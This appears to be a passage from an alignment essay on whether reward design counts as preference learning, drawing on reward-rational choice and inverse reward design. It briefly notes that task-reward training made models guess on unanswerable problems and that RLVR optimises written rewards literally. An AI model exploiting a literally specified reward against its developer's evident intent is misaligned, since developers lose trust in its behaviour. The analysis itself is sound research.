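Developers could also rely on habits from pretraining and earlier tuning, without adding a new reward. A language model has already learned from many examples of honest and considerate writing, and reinforcement learning on its own answers often changes old abilities less than training it to imitate examples does. This approach needs no new information from people, although the earlier training data contains a great deal of it.

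According to the same critique, friendly behaviour in current language models is some evidence that they have inherited good tendencies from human writing, but this evidence wouldn't apply to an agent whose behaviour came almost entirely from reinforcement learning. Such an agent might learn to predict what people feel without caring about them.

Training on a task reward has already weakened inherited habits in narrower cases. For example, it made models less likely to abstain on unanswerable problems. As with refusals, a KL penalty can at best preserve habits the starting model already has. Developers would still have to test which habits survived and decide which of the lost ones mattered.

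### The narrow and broad senses of preference learning

In the narrow sense, preference learning means training on comparisons of answers, while in the broad sense it means using any kind of evidence to learn what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes a similar distinction. It defines the true reward as an expression of the designer's preferences and treats a model fitted to people's choices as only one way to approximate that reward.

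Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the broad sense a mathematical form. They treat many kinds of human behaviour as a choice c from a set of options. If r is the reward the person has in mind, and ψ(c) is the behaviour that follows from option c, then

P(c | r) = e^(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all the options c′. In this formula, β measures how reliably people choose the better option. With two answers and β = 1, it becomes the Bradley-Terry formula used for reward models.

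The options can also be actions. Someone who switches off a robot could have let it continue, so the choice is evidence that they preferred it to stop. Similarly, someone who writes a reward function could have written a different one, and in that case ψ maps each possible reward function to the behaviour it would produce.

Suppose a developer rewards working code, then adds a penalty for large edits. If they care only about passing tests, the resulting behaviour is worth 1 point less to them than before. If they also care about easy review, it is worth 1 point more. With β = 1, the chance that they add the penalty is about 27% if they care only about tests and 73% if they also care about review. An observer who thought the two cases equally likely, then saw the developer add the penalty, should put the chance that the developer cares about review at about 73%.

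*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) similarly treats a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, to be interpreted in context because designers usually have particular situations in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explicitly assumes that designers are more likely to choose a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. A reward designed for solvable mathematics problems is therefore weak evidence that its designer wants a model to guess when a problem has no solution.

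An agent that took this into account could remain uncertain in unfamiliar situations and act cautiously. Ordinary RLVR instead optimises the written reward literally, even on prompts where the developer would have chosen another reward.

### Is writing a check preference learning?

Extra checks can replace comparison data when someone can name a requirement and test it. Choosing the checks and their weights still expresses what people want, but a critic could reply that this is ordinary specification. An engineer who states how much load a bridge must bear hasn't trained anything on human preferences, and neither has a developer who sets a 200-word limit.

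The critic could add that the broad sense of preference learning makes the opposing argument trivial. Even a reward for correct mathematics is one that someone chose. If that choice counts as preference learning, every system with a chosen reward would need it, and experiments couldn't help answer the question.

This reply is right about the training algorithm. GRPO only increases the probability of answers that meet a word limit, without inferring the developer's wishes from it. The formula from Jeon and colleagues shows how a system could learn from the developer's choice, but it doesn't show that RLVR does this. If people know a requirement in advance and can state it fully, "specification" is the clearer term.

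It is less convincing as an account of how developers arrive at many of these rewards. For example, the developers of GitHub Copilot's editing model realized from a falling acceptance rate that their bonus for several edits was a mistake. They learned something about what users wanted, even though the training algorithm didn't learn it from a set of comparisons.

Weights can require the same kind of learning. A test can measure how many programs work and how large the edits are, but it can't determine how many extra failures are worth accepting for shorter edits. A developer may already know the answer from a contract or a safety standard. Otherwise, the developer has to ask users or observe how users respond to different versions.

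It therefore seems reasonable to classify a reward as specification if people could have written it before seeing the model's answers, and as preference learning in the broad sense if their reactions to those answers changed it. A word limit is usually specification. A requirement for clear explanations may also start as specification, but developers will probably need readers to point out unclear explanations before they can turn it into useful criteria.
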